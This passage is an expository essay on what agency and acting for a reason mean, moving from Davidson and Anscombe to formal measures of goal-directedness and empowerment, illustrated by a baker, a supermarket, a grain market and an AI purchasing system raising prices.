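# Which systems have greater agency than humans, and what it means for a system to know why it acts

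## What agency is, and what it means to act for a reason

In philosophy, an agent is a being that can act, and agency is the exercise of that ability. Adult humans are agents on almost every account. Philosophers disagree about what acting requires, and therefore about whether animals, companies, states, markets and AI systems are agents too. The answer matters outside philosophy because people blame agents, bargain with them and ask them for their reasons, which would make little sense with something that isn't an agent, such as a landslide.

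Suppose a poor harvest leaves a region short of flour. A baker raises the price of a loaf. A supermarket company with several hundred shops raises its bread price after its pricing committee meets. Thousands of buyers and sellers bid against one another on the grain exchange, and the price of wheat rises by a fifth over the week, though nobody there chose that increase. An AI purchasing system that buys ingredients for a hotel chain raises the price it offers to mills and attaches a one-line explanation to the order.

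Four prices have gone up, one each for a baker, a company, a grain market and an AI system. We can ask which of the four acted, which is the most powerful, and which knows why its price rose. The grain market looks the most powerful, since its price feeds into the costs of the other three, but it seems the least likely to have acted or to know why its price rose. The baker plainly acted and can probably say why, but she affects only one street. The company and the AI system are harder to judge.

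### Doing something and having it happen

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry notes that, in a very broad sense, agency is virtually everywhere, because things that enter into causal relations act on one another. In this sense, a harvest acts on the price of bread. Philosophers usually mean something narrower by agency, the performance of intentional actions. Suppose a baker's sleeve brushes her price board and smears a 3 into an 8. Her arm caused the displayed price to go up, but this was something that happened to her rather than something she did. Wittgenstein asked what makes the difference, in a question quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) entry: what is left over if you subtract the fact that a person's arm goes up from the fact that the person raises it?

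A common answer is that the intention is left over, but an account of action must also cover things people do without meaning to. Donald Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, describes flipping a switch, which turns on a light, illuminates a room and, unknown to the person at the switch, alerts a prowler. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. It is intentional under some of them, such as "flipping the switch", and unintentional under "alerting the prowler". An event is an action if the agent meant it under at least one description. So if the baker's new price sends an old customer to the supermarket for good, she did drive him away, though she never intended to. Smearing the figure is different, because she didn't intend it under any description.

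On the grain exchange, each trader intended to buy or sell at some price, but nobody intended wheat to rise by a fifth. If the rise was an action of the market, then by this standard the market, as distinct from the traders, must have intended something by it.

### The reason someone has and the reason someone acts on

Davidson's account of what makes an action intentional, from a 1963 paper, became the core of the standard theory. On this account, anyone who acts for a reason has a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind and a belief that this particular action is of that kind. Davidson calls this pair the primary reason. "Pro attitude" is a deliberately broad term that covers desires, urges, tastes, moral views and a sense of duty. The baker wants to do what will keep her shop from losing money, and she believes that raising the price will do it. Her belief concerns the action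 under a description. She believes this of raising the price and not of driving away a customer, so the pair explains why she raises the price but not why she drives away a customer.

The desire and belief behind an action justify it, but only weakly. The justification can be written as an argument: any act that keeps the shop solvent has something desirable about it; this price rise will keep the shop solvent; so this price rise has something desirable about it. Davidson admits that such justification is "somewhat anaemic". A man might have a lifelong urge to drink a can of paint, give in to it one day, and not believe even then that it was worth doing. His reason shows only that drinking it had something desirable about it from his point of view.

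Davidson's second claim is that the pair also causes the action. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the debate, many of his contemporaries were convinced that reasons could not cause anything. One of their arguments was that causal claims rest on laws and repeated observation, whereas we can usually tell why someone acted without either. On their view, a reason explains an action by fitting it into a familiar pattern of rules, practices and aims.

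Davidson agrees that giving a reason redescribes the action and places it in a pattern, and that we can do this without knowing a law. But a person can have a reason for an action and perform it without acting for that reason, and fitting the action into a pattern doesn't show whether the person acted for it. In an example Davidson takes from the philosopher A. I. Melden, a driver nears a turn, knows that he ought to signal and how to do it, and raises his arm. He has a reason to raise it, but he might have raised it to wave to a friend.

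The baker could have two reasons for raising her price. Besides worrying about costs, she has long wanted to charge as much as her rival across the road, and she believes the new price will achieve that too. She has both pairs of attitudes when she picks up the chalk, and each would make sense of what she does, but she may have acted on only one of them. Davidson proposes that the pair she acted on is the one that caused her action.

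This is more a challenge to find a better answer than a proof, and some philosophers have taken it up. *Reasons for Action* (2011) argues that Davidson's answer has caused confusion, and offers a "minimal and formal" account of how an agent's own reasons explain what she does. But most philosophers of action still think that reasons explain actions by causing them, in large part because of the two-reasons case.

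Causation isn't enough either, as Davidson himself saw. *Intention*, Ferrero's survey of Davidson's views, quotes his case of a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief have caused the movement they would justify, but he has not acted intentionally. The attitudes must cause the action "in the right way", and Davidson despaired of spelling out what the right way is. This makes it hard to identify a system's reasons from a causal diagram alone, whether the system is a brain, a committee or a computer program.

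Davidson also changed his mind about intention. In 1963 he thought that mentioning someone's intention only redescribed the action by its primary reason. But if the baker decides on Sunday night to raise the price on Monday, she has an intention before she has done anything about it. Davidson came to accept intentions as states in their own right, and most philosophers of action have followed him. An intention in this sense is a commitment, not merely a strong wish. It settles what to do, and further plans can build on it.

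### Good reasons, operative reasons and plain causes

The word "reason" has so far had two meanings. A normative reason, in T. M. Scanlon's phrase, is "a consideration that counts in favour of" acting in some way, whether or not anyone acts on it. A motivating reason is the consideration for which someone in fact acted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) entry illustrates the difference with a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. That the tax will reduce child obesity is a good reason for it, even if she is corrupt and her own reason is that it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The supermarket's pricing committee could be in the same position. The shortage may fully justify a higher bread price even if the committee's actual reason for raising it is to increase the profit margin.

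Some reasons explain an action without being either of these. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Reasons for Action* uses the example of Othello, who kills Desdemona in the false belief that she has been unfaithful. Nothing favours the killing. Her supposed infidelity motivates him, but the fact that he believes in it explains the killing. The distinction matters when someone is wrong about the facts. Suppose the flour shortage is only a rumour. The baker's motivating reason is the shortage, which does not exist, and the fact that she believed in it explains her act.

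Philosophers disagree about whether someone in her position has a normative reason to raise the price. In Bernard Williams's version, a man orders a gin and tonic and gets a glass of petrol that looks just like one. Objectivists hold that he has no reason to drink it, because only the facts count. Perspectivists hold that he does, because drinking it is reasonable given what he reasonably believes. Objectivists can accept that he acts rationally and still deny that anything real favours his drinking it.

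Some causes are not reasons for the agent in any sense. Suppose the baker slept badly and, because she was tired, rounded the price up to the next whole pound. The bad night helps explain the price, but it didn't count in favour of rounding up, and she didn't think it did. Ordinary answers to "why did the price rise?" mix all these kinds of explanation together. That does little harm in a shop but more in an argument about agency, because everything that happens has causes, and even a long and accurate list of them doesn't show that anyone had a reason.

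### Telling whether something is an agent

Davidson had human beings in mind, and he later argued that only creatures with language have the attitudes his account requires. Others set the bar lower. Christian List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives three conditions for an intentional agent:

- It has states that represent how things are, which play the part of beliefs.
- It has states that set out how it would like things to be, which play the part of desires or goals.
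- It can interact with its surroundings on the basis of both, so as to pursue its goals in line with its beliefs.

In his simple example, he believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea, and goes to the kitchen. The conditions don't mention consciousness, language or a body. The AI purchasing system has stock figures and supply forecasts, a target to meet and the means to place orders, so it is at least a candidate for agency. The company likewise has sales reports, objectives and staff. It is less clear that the grain market meets the second condition. Its price varies with how much wheat there is, but it is hard to say what the market would want.

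Daniel Dennett proposed using prediction to check whether a system has such states. His *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) defines that stance as the strategy of attributing beliefs and desires to a system, then predicting that it will do whatever would be rational given them. Anything that this strategy predicts and explains is an intentional system, "whatever its innards". Dennett compared it with two other strategies. Someone taking the physical stance would forecast the purchasing system's next offer by tracing currents through its processors. Someone taking the design stance would ignore the hardware and read the specification, assuming that the system will behave as its designers meant it to, as Dennett puts it in a passage that *Grokking the Intentional Stance* quotes. Someone taking the intentional stance would reason that the system wants enough flour at the lowest cost and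 knows of the shortage, so it will bid early and high.

The test partly depends on how well other methods predict the system. Crediting a volcano or the solar system with aims doesn't help, because physics predicts them better. It helps enormously with people, and Dennett thought the same was true of some machines. Stephen Stich's *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes him as holding that some computers "undeniably are" intentional systems, because the intentional stance is the most efficient way to predict them. On his view, this is true whether or not they really have beliefs. Researchers have since built formal versions of the test.

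Critics object to that last concession. Most defenders of the standard theory are realists about the mind, who hold that a system has beliefs and desires only if the right states, with the right contents, exist inside it. They treat successful prediction as evidence of agency, not as what agency consists in. The two camps will agree about the baker, but they can disagree about any system whose behaviour can be explained by beliefs and goals when nothing in its internal workings corresponds to either. List takes a position somewhere between the two, arguing that if we can't explain a system's behaviour without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional justification for thinking that it is one.

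### What "greater agency" can mean

Someone who claims that a company or a machine has more agency than a human being could be claiming any of four things.

The claim may be about efficacy, which is how much a system can change the world in the direction of its goals. The baker can change the price of one loaf, while the company can change it in hundreds of shops. The exchange shifts more money than either, but a drought also shifts a great deal of money and isn't considered an agent. Unless the exchange has goals, its effects are a sign of influence rather than efficacy.

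Greater agency may mean more consistency in pursuing goals. A baker may forget to update her board, give a loaf to a neighbour who is short of money, and put off raising the price because it embarrasses her. List observes that a profit-maximising firm may fit *homo economicus*, economists' model of a self-interested and perfectly rational actor, better than any individual human does. Humans may well have less agency than such firms in this sense, though it isn't obvious that they should mind.

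A third reading concerns independence in setting goals. The hotel chain gave the purchasing system a target that, in this story, the system cannot replace, while the baker can ask herself whether she wants to keep running a bakery. Harry Frankfurt argued in an influential 1971 article that persons differ from other agents in having desires about which of their desires move them.

The fourth reading is better command of one's own reasons, meaning the ability to recognise what counts for and against an action, weigh it, and act on the result. The baker may see that her poorest customers can't afford the new price, and treat that as a reason against an increase that would suit her. Command and independence often go together, but a hired manager may weigh reasons very well while pursuing goals the owners chose.

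Philosophers dispute whether these last two belong to agency itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on agency, David Velleman objected that the standard theory captures only defective action, since a person can always disown the desires that move her, and the theory then leaves her out of her own action. Alfred Mele replied that the theory was only meant to explain intentional action, and that autonomy and self-control are refinements to explain separately. If Mele is right, the baker and the purchasing system might be equally agents, and the baker would have something in addition to agency.

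### What "knowing why" can mean

"Knowing why" is just as ambiguous. In the weakest sense, it means producing an explanation, as the purchasing system does when it writes "offer raised owing to reduced regional supply" and the supermarket does in a press statement. This shows very little about whether either knows why it acted in any stronger sense, since a template could print the purchasing system's line on every order.

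A stronger sense requires the explanation to be true, which means that the reason it cites must be the one that produced the action, as Davidson's "because" requires. The shortage may be real, and an excellent reason for a higher price, without being why the committee raised the price. If the committee wanted a larger margin, a statement that cites the shortage gives a normative reason instead of the motivating one, even if every fact in it is correct. Checking those facts therefore doesn't establish whether the explanation is true. One has to find out what would have happened to the price without the shortage, or without the desire for a larger margin.

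An economist a hundred miles away might correctly explain both the baker's price and the exchange's, but the economist's knowledge doesn't affect either price. The baker's knowledge seems to be of a different kind, because it guides what she does. She knows that she raised the price because flour had become more expensive, so she lowers it when deliveries resume, and if a customer shows her that the mill never raised its charges, she sees at once that her reason is gone. Anscombe, who approached intentional action through the question "Why?", thought that roughly this sort of knowledge was essential to it. A company can have the true explanation without being guided by it. Its press office may keep an accurate record of why the price rose while the pricing software runs with no connection to that record.

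A purchasing system that lowers its offer as soon as supply recovers is responding to the right fact, but it may not represent that fact as its reason. Philosophers disagree about whether a system must represent its reason in order to act for a reason at all.

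## Agency as the pursuit of goals: definitions, measures and rankings

One way to avoid that dispute is to define agency without mentioning reasons. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers in biology, philosophy and the study of complex systems typically use the word for something like a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. This definition fits anything that takes in information and responds to it, so it puts the baker, the supermarket company and the purchasing system on one scale. Systems can have this capacity to different degrees, and the definition allows for some to have more of it than humans.

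Leaving out self-knowledge makes sense for many purposes. If a rival hotel chain is bidding for the same flour, its managers need to know how high the purchasing system will bid and whether it will find another mill if the first one refuses. They don't need to know whether the system could explain its choices. Similarly, a goalkeeper who dives the right way nine times in ten without knowing how she picks the side stops as many penalties as one who can describe her method. Observers can also check behaviour directly, whereas they would have to check a system's account of itself against its behaviour.

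The approach needs a way to distinguish pursuing a goal from reliably reaching the same outcome. For example, a stone rolling downhill reliably reaches the bottom, but hardly anyone thinks it is trying to get there.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) builds on Dennett's intentional and physical stances and compares two descriptions of the same behaviour. A device description is a rule that maps inputs to outputs. An agent description specifies a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best available action towards it. In their view, every physical system can be described in both ways, so what matters is which description describes its behaviour better.

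A falling stone is better described as a device, because Newton's laws give its parabola directly and a wish to reach the ground doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the room is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is much better described as an agent. It plays Go at a high level even without looking ahead, and its goal of winning takes one line to state, whereas describing it as a device means listing a vast number of apparently arbitrary weights.

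To calculate the result, the observer first collects possible device rules and gives each a prior weight. Each rule assigns some probability to the outputs that the system actually produced, and the weighted average of these probabilities is D. The observer then does the same for a collection of possible goals. For each goal, one works out the best action at every step and supposes that the agent takes a best action most of the time but errs at some unknown rate. Averaging over goals and error rates gives A. If the two kinds of description start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives:

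P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle follows a rule that can depend only on what is in the cell ahead and which way it last moved, which still allows over a hundred trillion rules. Described as an agent, it has one of four goals, one per balloon. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description made its path more than 200 million times as probable as the agent description did. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description made its path more than 900 times as probable as the device description did. Neither description suited a random walk of 100 steps, for which the probability of agency was 0.08.

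In another run, the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough. The formula still favored the agent description by a factor of nearly 100,000. This inefficient route gave much stronger evidence of agency than the direct route to the magenta balloon, because the blue balloon was hard to reach and a simple reactive rule would probably have failed. The formula therefore measures how confident an observer should be that something is an agent, not how much agency it has. Similarly, after watching a beginner for an hour, we can be more certain that she is trying to play chess than we can be about a grandmaster after seeing him make one move.

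The answer also depends on what the observer assumes about agents. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. When the researchers assumed that an agent keeps the same goal throughout, the device description did better. Once they allowed for an occasional change of goal, as happens with people, the agent description did far better.

Outside a toy grid, the observer also needs prior weights for an enormous range of descriptions. Orseau and his co-authors suggest favouring short ones, halving the weight for every extra bit of length. But the possible devices then include a program that can take any goal and work out the best actions for it. Any agent can therefore be described as a device by adding the fixed length of that program, which limits how much more probable the agent description can become than the device description. They suggest also giving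 less weight to descriptions that need more computing time, which weakens this effect.

### How well a goal predicts a choice

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to a graded scale. It defines maximum-entropy goal-directedness as how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than random guessing would.

One begins with a causal model of what the system observes, what it can choose and what outcomes follow. Next comes a candidate goal, expressed as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. A system might pursue this goal expertly or badly, so the method considers every level of success that is possible. For each level, it takes the most random pattern of choices that would achieve it. This is the "maximum entropy" part, and it keeps the model from assuming anything about the system beyond its degree of success. The score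 comes from whichever of these patterns best predicts the system's real choices. For a single decision among n options:

score = max over β of [average of ln p(choice)] − ln(1/n)

Here p(choice) is the probability that the model assigns to the option the system took. The model makes the probability of each option proportional to exp(β × expected utility). When β is zero, all options are equally likely, and as β grows, the probability concentrates on the option with the highest expected utility. If there are several decisions, their contributions are added together. The unit is the nat because the logarithms are natural.

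MacDermott and his co-authors illustrate this with a mouse that can smell whether a piece of cheese is to its left or its right. Random guessing gives each direction a probability of one half, and ln(1/2) is −0.69. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best model predicts every move with certainty. Its average log-probability is ln 1, or 0, so the score is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, which is ln 2. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best model also gives that move a probability of 0.8. The average log-probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, and the score is 0.19. The same arithmetic gives the other rows here:

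| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Average log-probability under the best model | Score (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.69 |
| 90% | −0.33 | 0.37 |
| 80% | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 50% | −0.69 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 0% | 0 | 0.69 |

A mouse that gets the cheese four times out of five scores just over a quarter of the maximum, so occasional lapses lower the score sharply. In the bottom row, a mouse that avoids the cheese every time scores as high as one that always finds it, because neither result is likely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that the score could be given a minus sign when behaviour does worse than chance, but they leave this out for simplicity.

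The table would be the same for a thermostat. One that turns the heating on whenever the room is too cold and off whenever it is too warm scores 0.69 nats on each decision, which is the most a human can score when choosing between two options. The score depends on how consistently choices serve a goal, not on the chooser's power, so a head of state choosing between war and peace has the same maximum score.

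The maximum score is higher for larger problems. It is ln 10, or 2.3 nats, for one choice among ten prices, and 693 nats for a thousand on-off decisions. MacDermott and his co-authors explain this by interpreting the score as an amount of evidence, since a larger problem gives more opportunity to see that a system isn't acting at random. But a thermostat that makes a thousand on-off decisions could then score far higher than a baker who sets one price, so ranking the two requires giving them comparable problems.

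Having more power can even lower a system's goal-directedness score. MacDermott and his co-authors found in a simulated grid that when they made the target area larger, and so easier to reach, the best possible behaviour scored lower for that target. Success is weak evidence that a system is trying to succeed if many courses of action would work. By the same logic, if a supermarket company is so dominant that it would stay in profit whatever prices it chose, its pricing shows no goal-directedness towards staying in profit.

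All this assumes that the observer has a goal in mind. If not, one can search through a class of utility functions and keep the highest score, but in realistic settings that search takes a lot of computation and may miss the best candidate. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a method that needs less computation. They take the probability of getting a given pattern of behaviour by picking a reward at random and finding a near-optimal way to pursue it, and divide this by the probability of getting the same pattern by picking behaviour at random. A classifier, a program trained to sort examples into types, can estimate the ratio. They trained one on 10,000 small artificial decision problems, and the most useful clue was whether the behaviour involved staying put. Behaviour rated as more goal-directed tended to involve moving to places from which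 more of the other places could be reached.

### Control over what happens next

Keeping options open is the idea behind another measure, empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It treats a system's actions as signals sent into the world and its later observations as signals received. Information theorists call the most information that a channel can carry its capacity. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel that runs from what a system does to what it observes afterwards:

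empowerment = max over p(a) of Σ p(a) p(o|a) log₂ [p(o|a) / p(o)]

In this formula, a is an action and o is the observation that follows. The sum measures how much the observation reveals about the action, and the maximum is over all the ways the system could distribute its choices. If three actions lead to three observations that never overlap, empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If every action leads to the same observation, empowerment is zero.

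Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, show how this works in a small maze. An agent can go left, go right or visit a cue. One side has cheese and the other has an electric shock, with equal chances of either arrangement, and the cue shows which side has the cheese. An agent that goes left or right stays there and keeps observing what it found. At the start, left and right each offer an even chance of cheese or shock, so they count as one action. Visiting the cue is the only alternative, so empowerment is 1 bit. If the agent goes straight to one side, its empowerment falls to zero because it can't leave. If it visits the cue first, it knows what each of its three actions will lead to, and its empowerment rises to 1.58 bits.

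Wilson and colleagues label the three values low, intermediate and high agency, but the same agent can have any of them, depending on where it is and what it has just learned. Empowerment seems to describe a system's situation at least as much as the system itself. For example, a prisoner in a locked cell has very little empowerment, but we would not usually conclude that she is less of an agent than her guard.

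The formula also leaves out goals. A person who flips switches at random in a power station's control room could do as much as the engineer on duty. Wilson and his co-authors call this capacity potential empowerment and distinguish it from actual empowerment, which takes the agent's preferences into account. In an example they borrow from their co-author Polani, a football player with the ball could send it almost anywhere, but in front of an open goal she will only shoot, so her actual empowerment is small. In the maze, an agent that loves cheese always visits the cue and then goes to the cheese. Its actual empowerment is zero throughout, while its goal-directedness would be as high as possible. The two measures can therefore rank the same pair of systems in opposite orders.

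Wilson and his co-authors call the control a system has "objective empowerment" and the control it believes it has "subjective empowerment". A company whose managers overestimate their influence on customers has more subjective than objective empowerment.

The biologist Michael Levin proposed a measure based on goals in *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (2019). A system's "cognitive light cone" is the reach in space and time of the goals it can pursue. The name comes from physics, where an event's light cone contains everything that a signal from it could affect. Levin's cone includes only what a system works towards, not everything it influences. If the baker means to hand the shop on to her daughter in twenty years, her cone is one street wide and two decades long. If the purchasing system works towards keeping hotels in fifteen countries supplied until the end of the quarter, its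 cone is much wider but shorter.

We can look for a goal that is twenty years away without waiting twenty years. MacDermott and his co-authors prove that if a system's choices can affect a later outcome only through some set of intermediate conditions, then the system is at least as goal-directed towards those conditions as towards the outcome. If this week's decisions can affect the daughter's inheritance only through the shop's survival next year, then pursuing the inheritance must show up as pursuing the shop's survival. It is harder to decide whose cone is bigger, because the baker's extends further in time and the purchasing system's extends further in space.

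### When one profile outranks another

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, conclude that a single scale is the wrong tool for anything beyond the simplest agents. They treat each agent as a point in a space with many dimensions. Its position is its agential profile, which records how far it has each of seven capacities:

- Representation: detecting and representing its surroundings, its own state and the actions open to it.
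- Goal-directedness: having or acquiring goals, and using its resources to pursue them.
- Expectation: combining these to assign expected values to the available actions.
- Decision-making: selecting and starting an action on the basis of expected value or some other criterion.
- Planning and self-monitoring: forming and carrying out sequences of actions over time.
- Learning: noticing when results differ from expectations, and revising the expectations.
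- Autonomy: exercising the other six more or less without outside control.

More sophisticated agents have further capacities, among them self-reflection, joint planning and regulating themselves by norms. Chai and Railton place the larva of a sponge at the low end. It has no real nervous system, but it can swim towards light, dodge threats and find a place on a reef to settle. They put a robot vacuum cleaner at a similar level, since it maps a room and responds to dust. Both differ from a grain of sand in a current, even one that traces the same path, because they use information and internal resources to get something done. Chai and Railton also allow that an organised group may be an agent in its own right.

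Others divide agency differently. Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024), uses five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and acting for reasons. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), use autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Both lists include efficacy, which is not one of the seven capacities. If a company became more powerful without getting better at planning or learning, its profile would therefore change on these two accounts but not on the seven-capacity account. Dung treats acting for reasons as a dimension of agency rather than a requirement, so a system that never acts for reasons can still be an agent, with a lower profile.

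On any of these accounts, one system clearly has more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one, which economists call dominance. An adult human dominates a sponge larva. The vacuum cleaner learns a map and the larva can't plan, but nobody sets the larva's task or switches it off. If that gives the larva more autonomy, neither dominates the other. The purchasing system may represent its surroundings and estimate values better than the baker does, but she decides for herself whether to stay in business, so neither dominates in that case either.

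This differs from a tie, in which a slightly better forecasting program would put the purchasing system ahead. Here, that improvement wouldn't settle the comparison, because the baker would still have more autonomy.

The more dimensions there are, the less often one system dominates another. If dimensions were independent and one of any two systems was always ahead on each, one system would dominate the other in one pair out of eight with four dimensions, and in one pair out of 64 with seven. But real capacities aren't independent. Chai and Railton stress that the capacities they describe work together, and a system that learns well will probably also have more accurate expectations. Dominance should therefore be more common than these figures suggest, but a sweeping claim that companies or machines have greater agency than people still has to hold on every dimension.

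Weighting the dimensions and adding them up gives a complete ranking. A system that dominates another scores higher under any positive weights. When neither dominates, each is ahead on some dimension and ranks first if that dimension gets nearly all the weight. A weighted score is still useful for a stated purpose. A regulator worried about accidents has good reason to give extra weight to efficacy and autonomy, while someone interested in blame or moral status might reasonably use other weights.

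### Relative to what?

Profiles and single scores both rely on there being a fact about how goal-directed a system is. Abel and his co-authors argue that there is no such fact until someone chooses a frame of reference, which consists of four commitments.

One of these commitments is a boundary between the system and its surroundings. Niels Bohr's example was a person holding a stick, which we might count as part of the person or part of the world. The purchasing system has the same ambiguity. If the hotel chain's staff correct its targets every week, the software and staff together adapt to far more than the software alone. Another is a set of causal variables, which determines whether the system or something outside it counts as the source of an action. Whether a causal model contains an agent at all can depend on which variables are chosen.

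The frame also has to include a standard for what counts as a meaningful goal. Without one, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees perfectly fits the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, and a rock could be said to have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Researchers who infer goals from behaviour have long known that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. The frame must also specify which changes count as adapting. A program that always gives the same response to the same input is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if only a change in its rule counts.

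Abel and colleagues describe their case as purely philosophical, and they offer neither a formal definition of a frame nor a proof. Their examples do make it hard to deny that every measurement of agency involves choices like these. They also claim that the choices are arbitrary, which is less clear. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving fast relative to the track, and both measurements are valid. Physics has exact rules for converting one into the other, but nobody has such rules for agency. Researchers can still compare frames by how well they predict, which they mention as a possible way to choose. For example, a frame in which the rock wants to convince us doesn't help us predict where it will roll.

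A ranking may also stay the same when the frame changes. The dominance rule applies to frames as it does to capacities, so if the baker ranks above the thermostat on every boundary and every standard that anyone has a use for, the ranking holds whichever of those frames is chosen. The comparison between the baker and the purchasing system is less secure, because it could depend on whether the staff count as part of the system.

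*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) makes the problem with goals more precise by proving two results about attributing both a goal and beliefs about the environment to a system. Every system acts optimally under some such attribution, though the attribution may be trivial. For any deterministic behaviour, there is also an attribution under which that behaviour is the only optimal one. For example, a vending machine's behaviour is uniquely optimal if we attribute to it the belief that a single departure from what it actually does would permanently destroy all hope of achieving its goal.

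So behaving optimally for some goal can't distinguish agents from everything else, and McGregor and his co-authors present this as a challenge to tests like the one with the balloons. I think the tests still work, but only because they restrict which goals count. Orseau and his co-authors allowed four goals in their grid, and in general they would penalise long descriptions. A goal that spells out the vending machine's whole behaviour is about as long as the rule it replaces, so describing the machine as an agent makes the description no shorter. MacDermott and his co-authors measure only goals about outcomes, not about the system's own actions, because otherwise any deterministic system would get a perfect score for aiming to do exactly what it does. McGregor and his co-authors accept that some interpretations are more natural than others and that their framework can't yet identify which.

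Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their cases is a mouse in a grid with no cheese. Searching for cheese there looks just like wandering, and the maximum-entropy score is zero whatever the mouse does, even if it is desperate for cheese. MacDermott and his co-authors can answer that their score measures the evidence that certain variables provide, and that a lack of evidence needn't mean a lack of goals. Rajcic and Søgaard think it might help in such cases to estimate first what a system is capable of and then how fully it uses that capability.

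Adding a second mouse creates a different problem. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the smell of cheese, it has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move depends on the other's, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Bidders for flour face the same problem. This is a serious practical limit, but a quantity may still exist even if nobody can compute it. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this, and take the failure as a sign that the models are inadequate.

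Two studies looked for signs of goals inside the system, which might avoid these problems, but they got different results. Xu and Rivera fine-tuned copies of a language model with two kinds of training signal, one meant to resemble infrequent rewards and the other constant rewards. A classifier could tell from a copy's internal activity which kind it had been trained with, and to some extent it still could when the copies had trained on a different set of problems. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and tried to identify the task from the networks' weights. They did no better than chance. They conclude that networks can realise the same goal in so many ways that no common mark of it exists inside them. But their networks were tiny and linear, and they examined weights rather than activity, so their failure doesn't show that Xu and Rivera's result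 was spurious. Xu and Rivera's result is still limited as evidence about goals, because a difference in how often a training signal arrives is not the same as a difference in having goals.

Their best argument is about how finely to specify a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. An experimenter can separate some of these goals by offering olives or by feeding the mouse first, but no experiment can test every distinction. The untested distinctions often matter little for a ranking, because the mouse will score highly on every description that fits, but they matter a great deal for predicting what it will do somewhere new. MacDermott and his co-authors admit that a true goal and one that merely correlates with it can be equally good predictors until circumstances change.

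The two sides are closer in practice than the title of Rajcic and Søgaard's paper suggests. Rajcic and Søgaard are willing to keep the measures as useful heuristics, so long as researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. They argue that a score describes the fit between a system and somebody's model of it, not a property of the system itself. Dennett's followers can accept that fairly easily. Realists about the mind will reply that whether the mouse wants cheese is a fact about the mouse, however limited our behavioural evidence is.

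The same gap in the evidence exists for people, since the baker's new price fits more than one motive. But we can also ask her why she changed it. Some philosophers think that if she weren't able to answer, she wouldn't be acting intentionally at all.

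## The view that a full agent must know why it acts

The best-known source of this idea is *Intention* (1957), by the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. She defines intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense we use to ask people for their reasons. She clarifies this sense by examining answers with which people reject the question.

One of these is "I wasn't aware I was doing that". If a customer asks the baker why she is smearing her price board with her sleeve, and she hadn't noticed, she isn't smearing it intentionally. To act intentionally, she must know what she is doing under the description in the question. Singh's *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons* gives the example of someone who sprays grass killer on a lawn, thinking it is weed killer. Asked "Why are you spraying grass killer?", the person is startled and says only "This is grass killer?",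 but if asked "Why are you spraying the lawn?", they can answer that they are doing it to kill the weeds.

People can also reject the question when they know what happened. Someone whose body jerks as she falls asleep knows that it jerked, but the movement was involuntary. Someone who gasps at the hiss of a snake can say what made her gasp, but the hiss caused the gasp and wasn't her reason for it. And if the baker says she will be late tomorrow because she is always late on Mondays, she is giving evidence for a prediction, not saying what would be good about being late.

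"For no particular reason" is different, because someone who gives that answer accepts the question. Anscombe compares it to answering "None" when someone asks how much money you have in your pocket. She even allows "I don't know why I did it". On her account, someone can act intentionally without knowing why, but not without knowing what she is doing. But Anscombe thought such answers have to be exceptions. If nobody ever had anything to say except "for no particular reason", there would be no such question as "Why?" and no intentional action.

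### From knowing what to knowing why

Anscombe's main example is a man working a pump. Why is he moving his arm up and down? He is pumping water. Why is he pumping? He is replenishing the water supply of a house. Why is he doing that? He is poisoning the people who live there, because the water is contaminated. As with Davidson's light switch, this is one action with four descriptions, but Anscombe is interested in their order. Each answer describes the action more broadly and gives the aim of the action under the previous description. If the questions continue, the answers eventually mention something that isn't happening yet, such as the deaths of the people in the house. From there, the answers express only the intention with which he is acting.

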